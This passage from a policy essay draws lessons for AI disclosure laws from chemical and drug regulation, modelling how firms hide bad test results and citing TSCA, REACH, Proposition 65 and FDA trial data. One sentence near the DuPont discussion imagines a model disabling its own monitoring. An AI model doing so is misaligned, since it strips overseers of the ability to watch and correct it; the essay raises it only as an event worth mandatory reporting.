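Suppose instead that having no data on file means losing 30 in sales. Testing is now clearly worthwhile, but after a bad result the firm can either publish and lose 50, or withdraw the product, say nothing and lose 30. It withdraws, so testing costs 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8 on average. The rule has succeeded in keeping a dangerous product off the market. But outsiders can't tell the firm from one that never ran a test, so they don't learn what the danger was, and a competitor may be about to build the same thing.

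American federal agencies have done something similar for decades under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires them to write a long impact statement before any project that would significantly affect the environment. Agencies often add enough protective measures to bring the expected harm below that threshold and then skip the statement. Karkkainen thinks such cases probably make up a large share of the roughly 50,000 findings of "no significant impact" that agencies issue each year. He counts this as a partial success, since some projects become less harmful. But the law doesn't clearly oblige agencies to carry out the measures, few agencies check whether they worked, and no one writes the full study.

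Registration can close the gap. The firm must enter every test in a register before starting it, only registered tests count as data on file, and the duty to report survives even if the firm withdraws the product. Drug law applies a similar rule to clinical trials. If a firm withdraws after a bad result, the register shows a test with no reported result, so officials no longer need luck to notice. A penalty of slightly more than 20 for the missing result makes silence, at 30 plus the penalty, more expensive than publishing at 50. Without the register, and with officials catching one offender in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 200. With registration, the average cost of testing rises to 12, which is still far below 30, so the firm tests and then reports what it finds.

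| Rule | Average cost of not testing | Average cost of testing | What the firm does | Do outsiders learn of a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish what you know | 0 | 12 | Doesn't test | No result exists |
| The same, plus a fine of 1 that officials impose one time in ten | 0.1 | 12 if it publishes, about 2 if it hides a bad result | Doesn't test | No result exists |
| No data on file costs 30 in sales | 30 | 8 | Tests, and withdraws the product if the result is bad | No |
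| The same, plus registration and a penalty above 20 for a missing result | 30 | 12 | Tests and reports | Yes |

The firm could also run the test secretly first and register a repeat only if the secret run went well. That costs 2 for the secret run, 2 more in the 80% of cases where the firm goes on to the official test, and 30 in the 20% of cases where it gives up. The average is 9.6, which is 2.4 less than honest registration costs. To deter this, the expected penalty for unregistered testing has to exceed 2.4, so if officials catch one firm in ten, the fine must be more than 24.

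Secret rehearsals are a bigger worry in AI than in most industries because an automated test that a developer runs on its own computers may cost almost nothing to rehearse. A trial of whether novices can follow a model's instructions in a real laboratory is hard to rehearse unnoticed. Registration therefore suits expensive tests with outside participants better than routine benchmarks. For benchmarks, a log of every run, open to an auditor, would probably work better.

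Closing the gap can also make the firm avoid testing again. Suppose having no data would cost it 10 in lost sales. If it can hide a bad result, testing costs 4 on average, so it tests. Once registration forces it to publish, testing costs 12, so it chooses not to test. A drafter who adds a register may therefore have to raise the cost of having no data at the same time.

The cost of not testing must be even higher for firms that already expect a bad result. Suppose a firm has $30 million in sales at stake and thinks a $2 million test is 70% likely to go badly. If it can hide the result, testing has an expected cost of $23 million, so it tests. If it must publish, the expected cost rises to $37 million, so it gives up the sales instead. Officials should treat that choice as a reason to investigate, because the firm probably suspects a problem.

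### When a duty to publish discourages testing

In the example, a good result was worth nothing to the firm. Suppose instead that it brings in 10 of extra sales, and that having no data again costs the firm nothing. If the firm may hide bad results, testing earns it 0.8 × 10 − 2, or 6 on average, so it tests. If it must publish everything, the expected loss of 10 from bad results turns that gain of 6 into a loss of 4. The firm then stops testing, and buyers get neither good nor bad results.

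Joseph Farrell in 1986 and Shavell in 1994 had already observed that firms investigate more when they may keep the results to themselves. Polinsky and Shavell proved that the public can be better off as a result. In their model, voluntary disclosure makes testing more valuable to firms because they can withhold a bad result and use a good one to escape the suspicion that buyers attach to silence. More firms therefore test, and more good news reaches buyers. But buyers never hear the bad news, so they sometimes buy what they shouldn't. Either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for the public, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which.

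In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the advantage of voluntary disclosure is that it gives buyers good news that helps them choose. A legislature that fears a catastrophe mostly wants the bad news, so in that respect the result is less of a threat to AI laws than it first appears. But the model also assumes that firms can't use what they learn to make a product safer. Real firms can, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat, so a rule that discouraged such checks would lose those repairs too. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how much testing firms actually give up.

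Strict liability gives a firm a reason to test its product even if the law makes it publish the results. The firm pays for all the harm it causes, so it wants to know the risk in order to set its price, and buyers no longer need to know it. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing when its product hurts someone. Buyers still bear the harm, so a duty to publish still discourages testing. Strict liability gives firms less reason to test for catastrophic risks, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A start-up worth $500 million has little more reason to investigate a risk of $50 billion in damage than a risk of $1 billion.

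### Duties to test, safe harbours and rewards

The most direct remedy is to require firms to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require firms to disclose the results, since the duty to disclose could no longer discourage testing. But officials know less than firms about what needs testing. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not check whether the smoke is poisonous. An AI statute that required a particular benchmark would have the same defect, and the gap between benchmark scores and behaviour in use would make it worse.

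A duty to file a named test by a set date lets officials see at once who hasn't filed. In the invented example, a certain fine of 3 would be enough to get the test run, because testing and paying the fine only after a bad result would cost 2.6. The fine would have to exceed 50 to get the bad result published as well. So modest penalties can prevent ignorance if they are certain, but preventing concealment takes large ones.

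Drafters can also make it harder for a firm to pass off concealment as ignorance. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can't certify that a firm knows nothing, whereas the state can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas. A statute could use that power by requiring a named executive to swear to a list of the serious risks the company has not tested. An honest company would lose little by signing, but a company hiding a result would have to put a false statement on record, and an employee who knew better could report it.

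A safe harbour instead makes bad news cheaper to publish. Suppose that lawsuits and fines make up 25 of the 50 that the firm loses by publishing a bad result, and that the law removes them for firms that report promptly. Publishing then costs 25, less than the 30 the firm would lose by quietly withdrawing the product, so it publishes without needing a register. But the product may then stay on sale even though its danger is public, so somebody needs the power to act on the report.

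A safe harbour does nothing if there is no penalty for ignorance, because testing would still cost 7 on average and not looking would cost nothing. The Endangered Species Act shows this. Since 1982 it has let landowners harm some protected animals lawfully if they win approval for a conservation plan. For years few applied, because plans were expensive, approval was uncertain, and a landowner who went ahead without approval would probably escape notice. Then, under the Clinton administration, the prospect of protection for a small songbird, the California gnatcatcher, threatened development across much of southern California, and landowners began to negotiate. By September 2001 the government had agreed to more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres, and applicants had to supply species counts and habitat data to get them. Some landowners called this extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that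 the line between the two is a fine one.

Shielding the act of reporting removes a reason to hide results, but extending the shield to harm that the product later causes would remove a reason to find out about the danger in the first place.

The last option is for the government to pay for the information. There is an economic case for this even when firms have nothing to hide. Polinsky and Shavell show that if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm that must disclose gains exactly half of what the information is worth to society, so it will test too little. In the example, where staying ignorant costs the firm nothing, the government would have to pay it more than 12 for each test or more than 60 for each bad result reported. The expected payment is the same because one test in five gives a bad result. Sixty million dollars would be a small price for a warning that prevented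 a billion-dollar accident, but paying for bad results gives the most money to the firms with the most dangerous products. The government could instead pay an outside laboratory to test every product and hold the results, so the firm could not hide them.

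## Making the seller produce missing data: the record in chemicals

Legislators have applied versions of most of these remedies to the chemical industry, some for half a century. Each time, they mainly wanted to know how poisonous a substance is and how much of it reaches people. The laws differed mainly in who had to act first. Under US federal law, the regulator had to show that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order tests. The European Union required companies to provide data before they could sell a chemical. California exposed businesses to lawsuits unless they warned people or could prove that the risk was small. The Toxics Release Inventory only required factories to report yearly quantities.

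### Needing evidence to ask for evidence

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 to cover industrial chemicals, leaving pesticides, food and drugs to other laws. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its reviews in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already on the market. The agency could make a company test one of them only by writing a regulation. As GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) explains, officials first had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. They also had to find that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

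By April 1990 the EPA had complete test data for six chemicals and had not finished assessing them, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990). By 2005 it had required tests for fewer than 200 chemicals, about one in 300 of those on the market in 1979. Stephenson's 2006 Senate testimony for GAO, *Chemical Regulation*, reported that a single test rule took 2 to 10 years to finish. The pace later improved slightly. GAO's March 2013 report *Chemical Regulation* counted 34 chemicals that the EPA had ordered companies to test since 2009.

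The finding about exposure requires no suspicion of harm, but it was still hard to make because the companies held the exposure figures too. EPA officials told GAO that they would need one rule to collect the data companies already had and then a second rule to order the tests.

In 1998 the EPA instead launched the High Production Volume Challenge, which invited companies to volunteer basic data on about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in amounts of a million pounds or more a year. By 2006 companies were still refusing to do this for more than 200 of them, but the rest were over ten times as many as the EPA had covered with test rules. Companies could use existing studies or computer predictions instead of new tests, so the number of chemicals overstates how much the EPA learned. Even so, the legal procedure had kept the EPA from getting a good deal of information that seems to have been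 cheap to provide.

A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical and hand over any test data it already had. The EPA estimated that most notices contained no test data, and that only about 15% had any on health or safety. This is the "publish what you know" rule from the invented example of the $2 million test, and companies mostly did not test, as the arithmetic in that example predicts. Tests could take over a year, and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

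The EPA filled the gap with models that predicted a new chemical's effects from those of similar molecules. In a 2001 study of polymers by the manufacturer PPG Industries, the models predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very accurately but were wrong about the growth of algae in about a quarter of cases. Still, the EPA's reviews led to some action to reduce risk for more than 3,600 of the roughly 40,000 new chemicals it had examined. Predictions can evidently be useful to a regulator that has enough older test results to base them on.

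TSCA did little to supply those results. Companies had a standing duty to report evidence of substantial risk, but generally no duty to submit a test showing that an existing chemical was harmless. EPA officials said they wanted the reassuring results as well, to improve the models. The same gap would matter in AI, because an agency that hears only about alarming evaluations can't tell how unusual an alarming score is.

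Even good data might not have led to much regulation. Between 1976 and 2006 the EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under TSCA. In 1989 it tried to phase out most uses of asbestos, but a federal appeals court threw out the rule in 1991 for lack of "substantial evidence", as GAO recounted in 2009.

### The 2016 reform and its queue

In 2016 Congress rewrote much of TSCA. The EPA can now demand tests by issuing an order, without writing a regulation, and when it needs data to evaluate a chemical, it no longer has to find a possible risk first. Before the reform, a company could start making a new chemical after 90 days unless the EPA stepped in. Now the company must wait until the agency has reached a decision about the chemical's risk, even if that takes longer than 90 days.

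The EPA has not kept up with its deadlines for reviewing chemicals. Between 2017 and 2022 it completed 1,163 reviews of new chemicals, according to the National Law Review, and more than half took at least 181 days. GAO found that the agency typically met the 90-day limit for such reviews less than 10% of the time. The EPA also missed all but one of the later deadlines in its evaluations of the first ten existing chemicals.

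When officials are slow, companies lose sales under the new law, whereas the public bore the risk under the old one. The companies have complained to Congress. A January 2026 House draft would speed up decisions on new chemicals and change the criteria for regulating both new and old ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law* (2026). The Senate followed in February with a draft aimed mainly at new chemicals.

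Industry got this opening partly because the EPA's power to charge companies for the reviews was due to expire on 30 September 2026 (*Proposed TSCA Amendments*, by the law firm Wiley, 2026). Nearly everyone agrees the agency needs the money, but the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) points out that renewing the fees also lets Congress reconsider the rest of the statute. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Aidala thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make wider changes (*The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026).

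A drafter who wants an agency to approve AI models before release should expect the same pressure. If the reviewers' funding expires on a fixed date, companies waiting for approval get a regular chance to renegotiate the law.

### "No data, no market"

Under the EU's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which took effect in 2007, any company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply a standard set of data, which grows with the tonnage. The regulation's phrase for this is "no data, no market". Quantity alone triggers the duty, even if no one suspects the substance is harmful. EPA officials had asked for much the same power when they told GAO that they could review far more chemicals if production volume were enough to require tests.

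By May 2018, the last deadline for chemicals already on the market, companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations under REACH, covering about 21,500 substances. A registration doesn't require a full set of new tests, because REACH lets a company reuse old studies, argue from data on a similar substance or explain why a test is unnecessary.

Many of the dossiers were poor. Two German government bodies, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the Environment Agency, screened 1,814 registration dossiers from the first deadline, in 2010, which covered the chemicals sold in the largest amounts. In the resulting report, *REACH Compliance*, they judged 58% deficient. According to the Environment Agency, 27% fell short on at least two of the seven requirements checked, such as data on degradability or effects on reproduction. Of the rest, the screeners classed only one dossier as compliant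 and the others as "complex", so the deficient share could be higher than 58%.

Companies had often supplied a study, but an inadequate one. Two frequent faults were that the material tested was not the registered substance and that the laboratory had not followed the proper guidelines. A reviewer who checked only whether a study had been submitted would have missed both faults.

ECHA checks a new registration for completeness before it issues a number, but it examines data quality in only a sample of dossiers. The required sample was at first just 5%. If a company's data fall short, ECHA demands the missing information, and the company can normally go on selling in the meantime. The usual penalty for skipping a test is therefore having to run it later, if someone notices the omission.

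When ECHA demands missing data, it usually gets it. In a summary of roughly its first ten years, ECHA reported checking 1,780 dossiers and finding faults in most of them. Of the 1,442 cases it had closed, 1,235 (86%) ended with compliant information. The new data also led ECHA to flag 73 substances for a possible change in their official hazard classification and 11 for a fuller evaluation.

Estimates of how many files are deficient depend on how the sample is chosen. In 2018 ECHA asked for more information in 211 of 286 evaluations (74%), according to *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*, a page by Assent, which sells compliance software. But ECHA tends to pick files that look doubtful. The German institutes later examined smaller-volume chemicals, bringing their total to more than 3,800 dossiers of at least 100 tonnes a year, according to the BfR, the risk assessment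 institute. Assent puts the failure rate among dossiers chosen at random at 24%. Headlines from October 2018 collected by the Food Packaging Forum put it at about a third. Even the lowest of these figures means that thousands of registered substances probably lack data the law requires.

The EU has responded by checking more dossiers. In 2020 it raised the minimum share that ECHA must examine from 5% to 20%, and by the end of 2023 the agency had checked about a fifth of all full registrations. ECHA plans to cover around 30% of registered substances by 2027.

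REACH shows that a drafter can get a great deal of data by making sales depend on it, but that the data will be only as good as the inspection. A frontier AI regulator might receive a dozen reports a year, so officials could read every one and would have no good reason to inspect only a sample.

### One statute, 300 limits and a great many identical signs

California's Proposition 65 gave businesses a stronger reason to disclose risks. Failing to warn can cost up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and anybody may sue in the public interest. Karkkainen illustrates how far the burden of proof on businesses extends with a case against dentists who had not told patients that their fillings contained mercury. The plaintiffs offered no evidence that the fillings were harmful, but the court held that the dentists had to prove they were safe.

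The law also lets a state agency, the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment, set a numerical limit for a chemical, and a business that keeps exposure below that limit doesn't have to give a warning. Most companies can't easily produce a risk assessment that would hold up at trial, so they gave the state toxicity and exposure data and helped it justify official limits. California set nearly 300, and by the late 1990s nobody had challenged any of them in court. A review panel said that by federal standards this amounted to "100 years of progress".

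Meanwhile, warnings appeared on so many products and buildings that people stopped noticing them. Nearly all said that something contained a chemical "known to the State of California" to cause cancer or reproductive harm. Until 2018 most did not name the chemical, and they did not indicate how large the risk was. Almost all of them fail the swap test for boilerplate.

Both results arise because the statute protects a business from liability if it either stays below an official limit or copies the state's model warning. Setting a limit takes data, so companies that wanted one had to supply some. A company that was unsure about its product could print the warning without assessing the risk, and many did, since the law does not punish needless warnings. Businesses asked for limits mainly when a warning was expensive or legally unsafe, for example when it would scare off customers or when a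 factory couldn't tell which neighbours its emissions reached.

Factories had particular trouble because they had to work out the "affected area" themselves and warn people there conspicuously. Plaintiffs sued over newspaper notices and mass mailings that had reached too few people or the wrong districts, and juries decided whether the warning was adequate. Karkkainen thinks uncertainty about whether a warning would be judged adequate, more than any public reaction, pushed polluters to cut their emissions. David Roe, who helped write the law, credits it with an 85% fall in air emissions of listed carcinogens in California between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50% nationally. Roe is not a neutral source, and other regulations were tightening at the same time, but the gap is large.

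Product makers also took lead out of taps, crystal glassware, ceramics and the foil caps on wine bottles rather than put warnings on them. These changes reached people outside California, since few manufacturers make a separate version for one state. That makes it hard to isolate the law's effect on the levels of chemicals in people's bodies. Kristin Knox and colleagues (2023), of the Silent Spring Institute, a research group that studies chemicals and health, compared blood and urine samples from a federal health survey before and after California listed various chemicals. Levels of most of the chemicals fell nationwide, which could reflect a national effect of the law or a decline that would have happened anyway.

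The same study also found that after California listed bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, people's levels of it fell while levels of its unlisted relative bisphenol S rose. A rule that names particular hazards encourages companies to switch to substitutes, and an AI law that lists particular dangerous capabilities could similarly affect what developers measure.

Drafters of AI rules should be careful about what earns a safe harbour. If publishing an approved paragraph protects a developer, every developer will publish that paragraph. If protection instead depends on a test result below a stated threshold, developers have a reason to help officials find a sensible threshold and to produce the evidence for it. California's later fights over warnings have also raised free-speech objections, which any compulsory warning has to survive.

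### How much of the 45% was real?

The Toxics Release Inventory was Congress's response to the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India. It had no limits on pollution, and its cost was small: about $23 million a year for the EPA and, by an estimate of 2002, $1,100 per form for the companies. Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up* (2000), called it possibly the most successful environmental regulation of its decade. They reported that releases and waste transfers of about 330 chemicals fell by over 45% between 1988 and 1995, or 1.3 billion pounds. (The EPA's 44% is a separate calculation for releases.)

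In their account, the inventory worked by shaming the worst polluters. Journalists and campaigners ranked factories, and managers of those at the top of the list cut emissions to get off it. Other firms discovered waste they hadn't known about. By comparison, they noted, industrial emissions of the main Clean Air Act pollutants hardly fell in the same years, and emissions of two of them rose by about 5%.

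They acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. Companies estimated their releases and did not have to measure them. The EPA inspected about 3% of firms a year, and up to a third of covered facilities failed to report. Other regulations also applied to some of the chemicals and may have caused part of the fall.

A trend can be real even if the data behind it are inaccurate. If companies always reported half of what they released, the yearly figures would be wrong, but a 45% fall in them would still mean a 45% fall in pollution. If releases had not fallen at all, under-reporting would have had to worsen enough to raise the ratio of true to reported releases by about 80% in seven years. Random reporting errors are unlikely to do that.

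Relabelling can remove pollution from the count permanently. Some companies redefined their on-site recycling as "in-process recovery", which did not have to be included in the totals, so their reported figures fell although their factories operated as before. Fung and O'Rourke knew of these "phantom" reductions but still thought the overall record impressive. Later studies were less favourable. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* cites one that broke the data down by state, allowed for other influences and concluded that right-to-know programmes had "probably never had any net impact" on manufacturers' performance.

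Falling share prices may also have led firms to make real cuts in their releases. Prices dropped when companies first disclosed large releases, and a 1997 study found that the firms with the biggest drops later reported the biggest cuts. But the price drops were short-lived, and follow-up work traced most of the cuts to the way firms reported. No study reliably separates real cuts from those that existed only on paper. On this evidence, real cuts were probably a small share of the total and came mostly in the first years.

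Frontier AI reports will be just as open to relabelling. A company that must summarise the risks of "internal use" might start calling the same activity "testing", and one that must report incidents might reclassify some as bugs. Fixed definitions help, as does requiring companies to recalculate earlier years' figures whenever a definition changes, so readers can see how much of an improvement came from the new wording.

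### Old studies and an amnesty

TSCA also imposes a duty similar to the incident reporting required by the new AI laws. A company that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk must tell the EPA. The company first judges whether the information qualifies, and officials have no routine way to learn about a study the company decides not to send.

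In 1991 the EPA tested how well this was working by offering reduced penalties to companies that searched their files and sent in old studies. They would pay a fixed sum for each study, up to $1 million per company. The ordinary penalty under the 1976 act was up to $25,000 a day, so withholding a single study for a year could in theory cost about $9 million. More than 100 companies joined and submitted more than 10,000 studies that they had not previously reported.

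The programme was very successful at getting information and cost the government almost nothing. It was also a sign that the duty to report had been failing for years, since the studies had existed all along and the threat of heavy fines had not brought them out. Capped penalties worked better, presumably because companies could budget for them and because coming forward removed the risk of a much worse penalty. The programme forgave only late reporting and left companies liable for any harm the chemicals had done, so this narrow safe harbour did not reward ignorance.

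An amnesty still depends on a company's willingness to treat its own findings as evidence of risk. DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it found that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby, and within a few years it also knew that PFOA was in drinking water near the plant. DuPont reported neither finding to the EPA, during the amnesty or afterwards. The EPA learned of them in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company documents while suing on behalf of a farmer whose cattle had died.

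The EPA brought a case against DuPont in 2004. DuPont argued that it had not been obliged to report, and in December 2005, 24 years after the finding about the baby, it settled without admitting liability. It paid $10.25 million, the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained under an environmental statute, and promised another $6.25 million for environmental projects.

SB 53 and similar laws have the same weakness, since a company decides for itself whether a model's deception is serious enough to report, much as DuPont judged its own blood tests. Drafters could limit this discretion by listing events that developers must report however they interpret them. For chemicals, the list might have included any finding of a synthetic substance in a newborn, and for AI it might include any theft of model weights and any case of a model disabling its own monitoring. This would produce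 more false alarms, but officials rather than companies would decide which reports were serious.

### Where disclosure changed conduct

These laws differ largely in what happens to a company that files no data and to one that files poor data.

| Rule | Cost of filing nothing | Cost of filing something poor | What the rule yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA test rules, before 2016 | None until the EPA finished a regulation | A dispute with the EPA about a specific test | Test orders for fewer than 200 of 62,000 chemicals by 2005 |
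| TSCA notices for new chemicals, before 2016 | Manufacture was illegal, but a notice needed no tests | Little, since the EPA used models instead | Health or safety data in about 15% of notices |
| REACH | No legal sale | A demand for better data, if ECHA checked | About 21,500 substances registered by 2018, many with gaps |
| Proposition 65 | Lawsuits, unless exposure was provably low | None for a stock warning | Nearly 300 exposure limits, and warnings that people ignored |
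| Toxics Release Inventory | A fine, with few inspections | Little | Yearly quantities, mostly estimated, and a largely paper decline |
| TSCA duty to report substantial risks | A fine, if somebody found out | The same | More than 10,000 late studies under the amnesty |

Brett's article in the *California Law Review* reaches a similar conclusion by asking what makes companies change their behaviour. She compares three ways disclosure might work: by persuading the public or the company's own managers, by moving markets, or by having legal consequences. She finds little evidence for persuasion, and the effect on share prices was too brief to justify the cost of new equipment. That leaves legal consequences, which lay behind the two clearest successes she identifies, Proposition 65 and the environmental impact statement.

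Drinking water doesn't fit her argument well, because violations fell even though the yearly reports to customers imposed no extra burden for bad results. But those were violations of existing legal limits, so the reports may have worked because the limits were binding. SB 53 has no equivalent standard, so a developer's results can only be compared with limits it chose for itself.

Her evidence also suggests that timing matters. High levels of radon, a radioactive gas, usually get fixed when a buyer tests for it while purchasing a house, but rarely when owners test after moving in. The danger is the same, but during a sale the buyer can still refuse to sign. When an AI company publishes its report on release day, the equivalent chance to refuse has passed, so a regulator who is meant to act on the report needs to see it earlier.

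Brett recommends building indirect rewards into disclosure rules, such as a lighter reporting burden for companies that reduce their risk. An AI law might let a developer report less often once its tests show that a model is far below a dangerous level. This would be easy to offer, but it would give developers a reason to run weak tests, so an outsider would have to check the results before the developer could report less often.

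## Tying evidence to permission to sell: the record in drugs

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted the evidence for it. The FDA can refuse on everybody's behalf, much as a house buyer who finds radon can refuse to sign. This is the strictest kind of approval gate, and it has been in place for more than sixty years.

Since 1938 federal law had required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless officials objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the clock each time, and she had still not cleared it when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In response, Congress required companies in 1962 to show that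 a new drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which in practice means trials that compare patients on the drug with similar patients not taking it. Applications also no longer took effect automatically, and officials had to approve each one before the drug could be sold.

### The drugs already on sale

The 1962 law also covered drugs that the FDA had approved for safety alone since 1938. According to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences and its research council to assess more than 3,400 of them. By 1984 the FDA's count stood at 2,225 products found effective, 1,051 found not effective and 167 still undecided. Almost a third of the medicines that doctors had been prescribing therefore lacked adequate evidence that they did what their labels promised. (Some may have worked. The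 finding means that nobody had shown it.)

The review was slow. In May 2026 the FDA issued its final decision on a group of hormone combinations, in a case with a docket number from 1976. Five proceedings remain open, including one on amphetamines, and the agency lets those drugs stay on the market until it decides. The law required the same kind of evidence for old and new drugs, but only the makers of new drugs lost sales when a decision was delayed.

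The quality of the verdicts also depended on the reviewers. In the early 1970s an expert panel looked at 14 studies of the oral decongestant phenylephrine. Its manufacturer had paid for most of them, and only a few showed any benefit. The panel still judged the drug safe and effective, and according to Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*, it stayed on the market for another 50 years.

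Any AI statute that requires evidence before sale will have the same problem with models released before it takes effect. The 1984 ban on land disposal of untreated waste suggests a remedy, which is to set a date on which older models lose their permission to be sold unless their developers have supplied the evidence.

### What the full file contained

Before a company starts a trial that it hopes will support a drug's approval, it sends the FDA a protocol stating how the trial will work and which result will decide whether the drug succeeded. The company must later report every such trial to the FDA. This registration requirement is backed by a ban on sale, and it gave researchers an unusual chance to compare what the regulator knew with what the public could read.

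*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's conclusions about 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the conclusions published in medical journals, which the researchers searched for each trial.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
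|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The published articles presented 94% of the trials as successful, but the FDA judged 51% to be successful. The articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective on average, and between 11% and 69% more effective for individual drugs. Turner and colleagues could not tell to what extent companies had withheld papers and to what extent journals had rejected them.

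Much of the distortion came from published papers. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, which added 31 newer trials to the same set, reports that ten negative trials were published as positive because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Five more articles reported the negative result but concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked. Readers of the first ten could not have detected these changes without the FDA's copy of the original plan.

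Journals reported trials of later antidepressants more openly. A follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had reported seven of the 15 negative trials as negative, or 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is four of 37 trials; the 2008 paper counted three of 36.) Six negative trials were never published. The other two appeared only in a combined analysis, which reached a positive result by handling patients who dropped out differently from the original plan. Published results exaggerated the newer drugs' effect half as much as they had the older drugs'.

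Four drugs are a small sample, and all treat the same illness. Turner and colleagues think new rules on registering trials probably played a major part in the improvement, but add that lawsuits over antidepressants and a great deal of hostile research on them might have been enough to cause it on their own.

The approval requirement got the evidence to officials, who saw the failed trials and could weigh them. But it did not require anyone to show doctors the same evidence. The FDA's reviews of approved drugs were public, and Turner and colleagues used them, but few doctors consult these reviews, and drugs the agency refused usually had no public file.

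### What companies said when the FDA said no

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, the agency sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the deficiencies. For decades the FDA treated these letters as confidential, so the public learned of a refusal mostly from the company's press release.

In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015), six of the agency's staff checked how reliable those press releases were. They took all 61 applications that first received such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013, split each letter and press release into statements, sorted these into 64 subjects, and looked for matches. The press releases reflected 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14%. Companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and 13 press releases matched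 no statement in the corresponding letter.

The 14% match rate makes the companies look somewhat worse than they were, because the average letter contained 11 points and investors can do without some of the smaller ones. But the rate was hardly better for statements about safety (15%) or effectiveness (16%). Companies most readily disclosed demands for a new trial, mentioning them publicly in 19 of 32 cases. Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) suggests that such a demand sounds like a clear path forward. In seven letters, the FDA said that patients who took the drug had died at a higher rate than those who had not, but only one press release mentioned this.

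Companies disclosed even less at an earlier stage, when the FDA can refuse to review an application because too much is missing. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that companies revealed the existence of only 16 of the 103 refusal letters sent from 2008 to 2017, and only 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave in them. Even companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed only 14 of their 42 letters. The others, which had no such shareholders to inform, disclosed two of 61.

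Both papers were written by FDA staff, who had a view on whether the letters should be public. An agency task force had proposed publishing them in 2010. Outsiders could not check the counts because the letters were confidential. But the gaps are too large for a few disputed matches to explain, and Chahal and colleagues gave companies credit for even a partial mention of a reason.

The agency did nothing with the 2010 proposal for 15 years. Industry argued that the letters contained trade secrets. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner who had favoured publication, later said that the real obstacle was the number of staff needed to redact them.

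In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters under the slogan "radical transparency". Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*, pointed out that these letters concerned drugs the agency had later approved, and that most were already on its website. The real change came in September, when the agency released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It also promised to publish new letters promptly, naming the company but removing trade secrets.

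The promise has proved fragile. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* (2026), the FDA stopped releasing new letters in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed manufacturer. The agency confirmed the pause in July and resumed publication a few days later. In June Eva Temkin, a lawyer, told an industry meeting that publishing letters about unapproved drugs broke the agency's own regulations. On 12 November the trade press reported another apparent pause. The FDA then refused to approve two closely watched drugs, from Summit Therapeutics and Capricor Therapeutics, and both letters were online by 2 December.

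Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, now advises companies to write each press release on the assumption that investors will soon read the FDA's letter alongside it. If companies adopt that habit, publishing the letters will have improved companies' own statements as well as revealing more of the agency's views. But companies can't count on a letter being published while the policy depends on who runs the FDA, and the argument over publication will probably return when drug user fees come up for their next five-yearly renewal. A legislature that wants officials to publish their objections to an AI model should write that duty into the statute, with a deadline and a rule about who does the redacting.

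### Results that nobody has to hand over first

The approval requirement covers only the trials that companies use to seek approval. Universities and hospitals run thousands of others, and companies keep running trials after a drug goes on sale. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to enter many of these trials in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and post a summary of the results there within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, with extensions for some products not yet approved. The penalty for violations can exceed $10,000 a day, and federal funders can withhold grant money.

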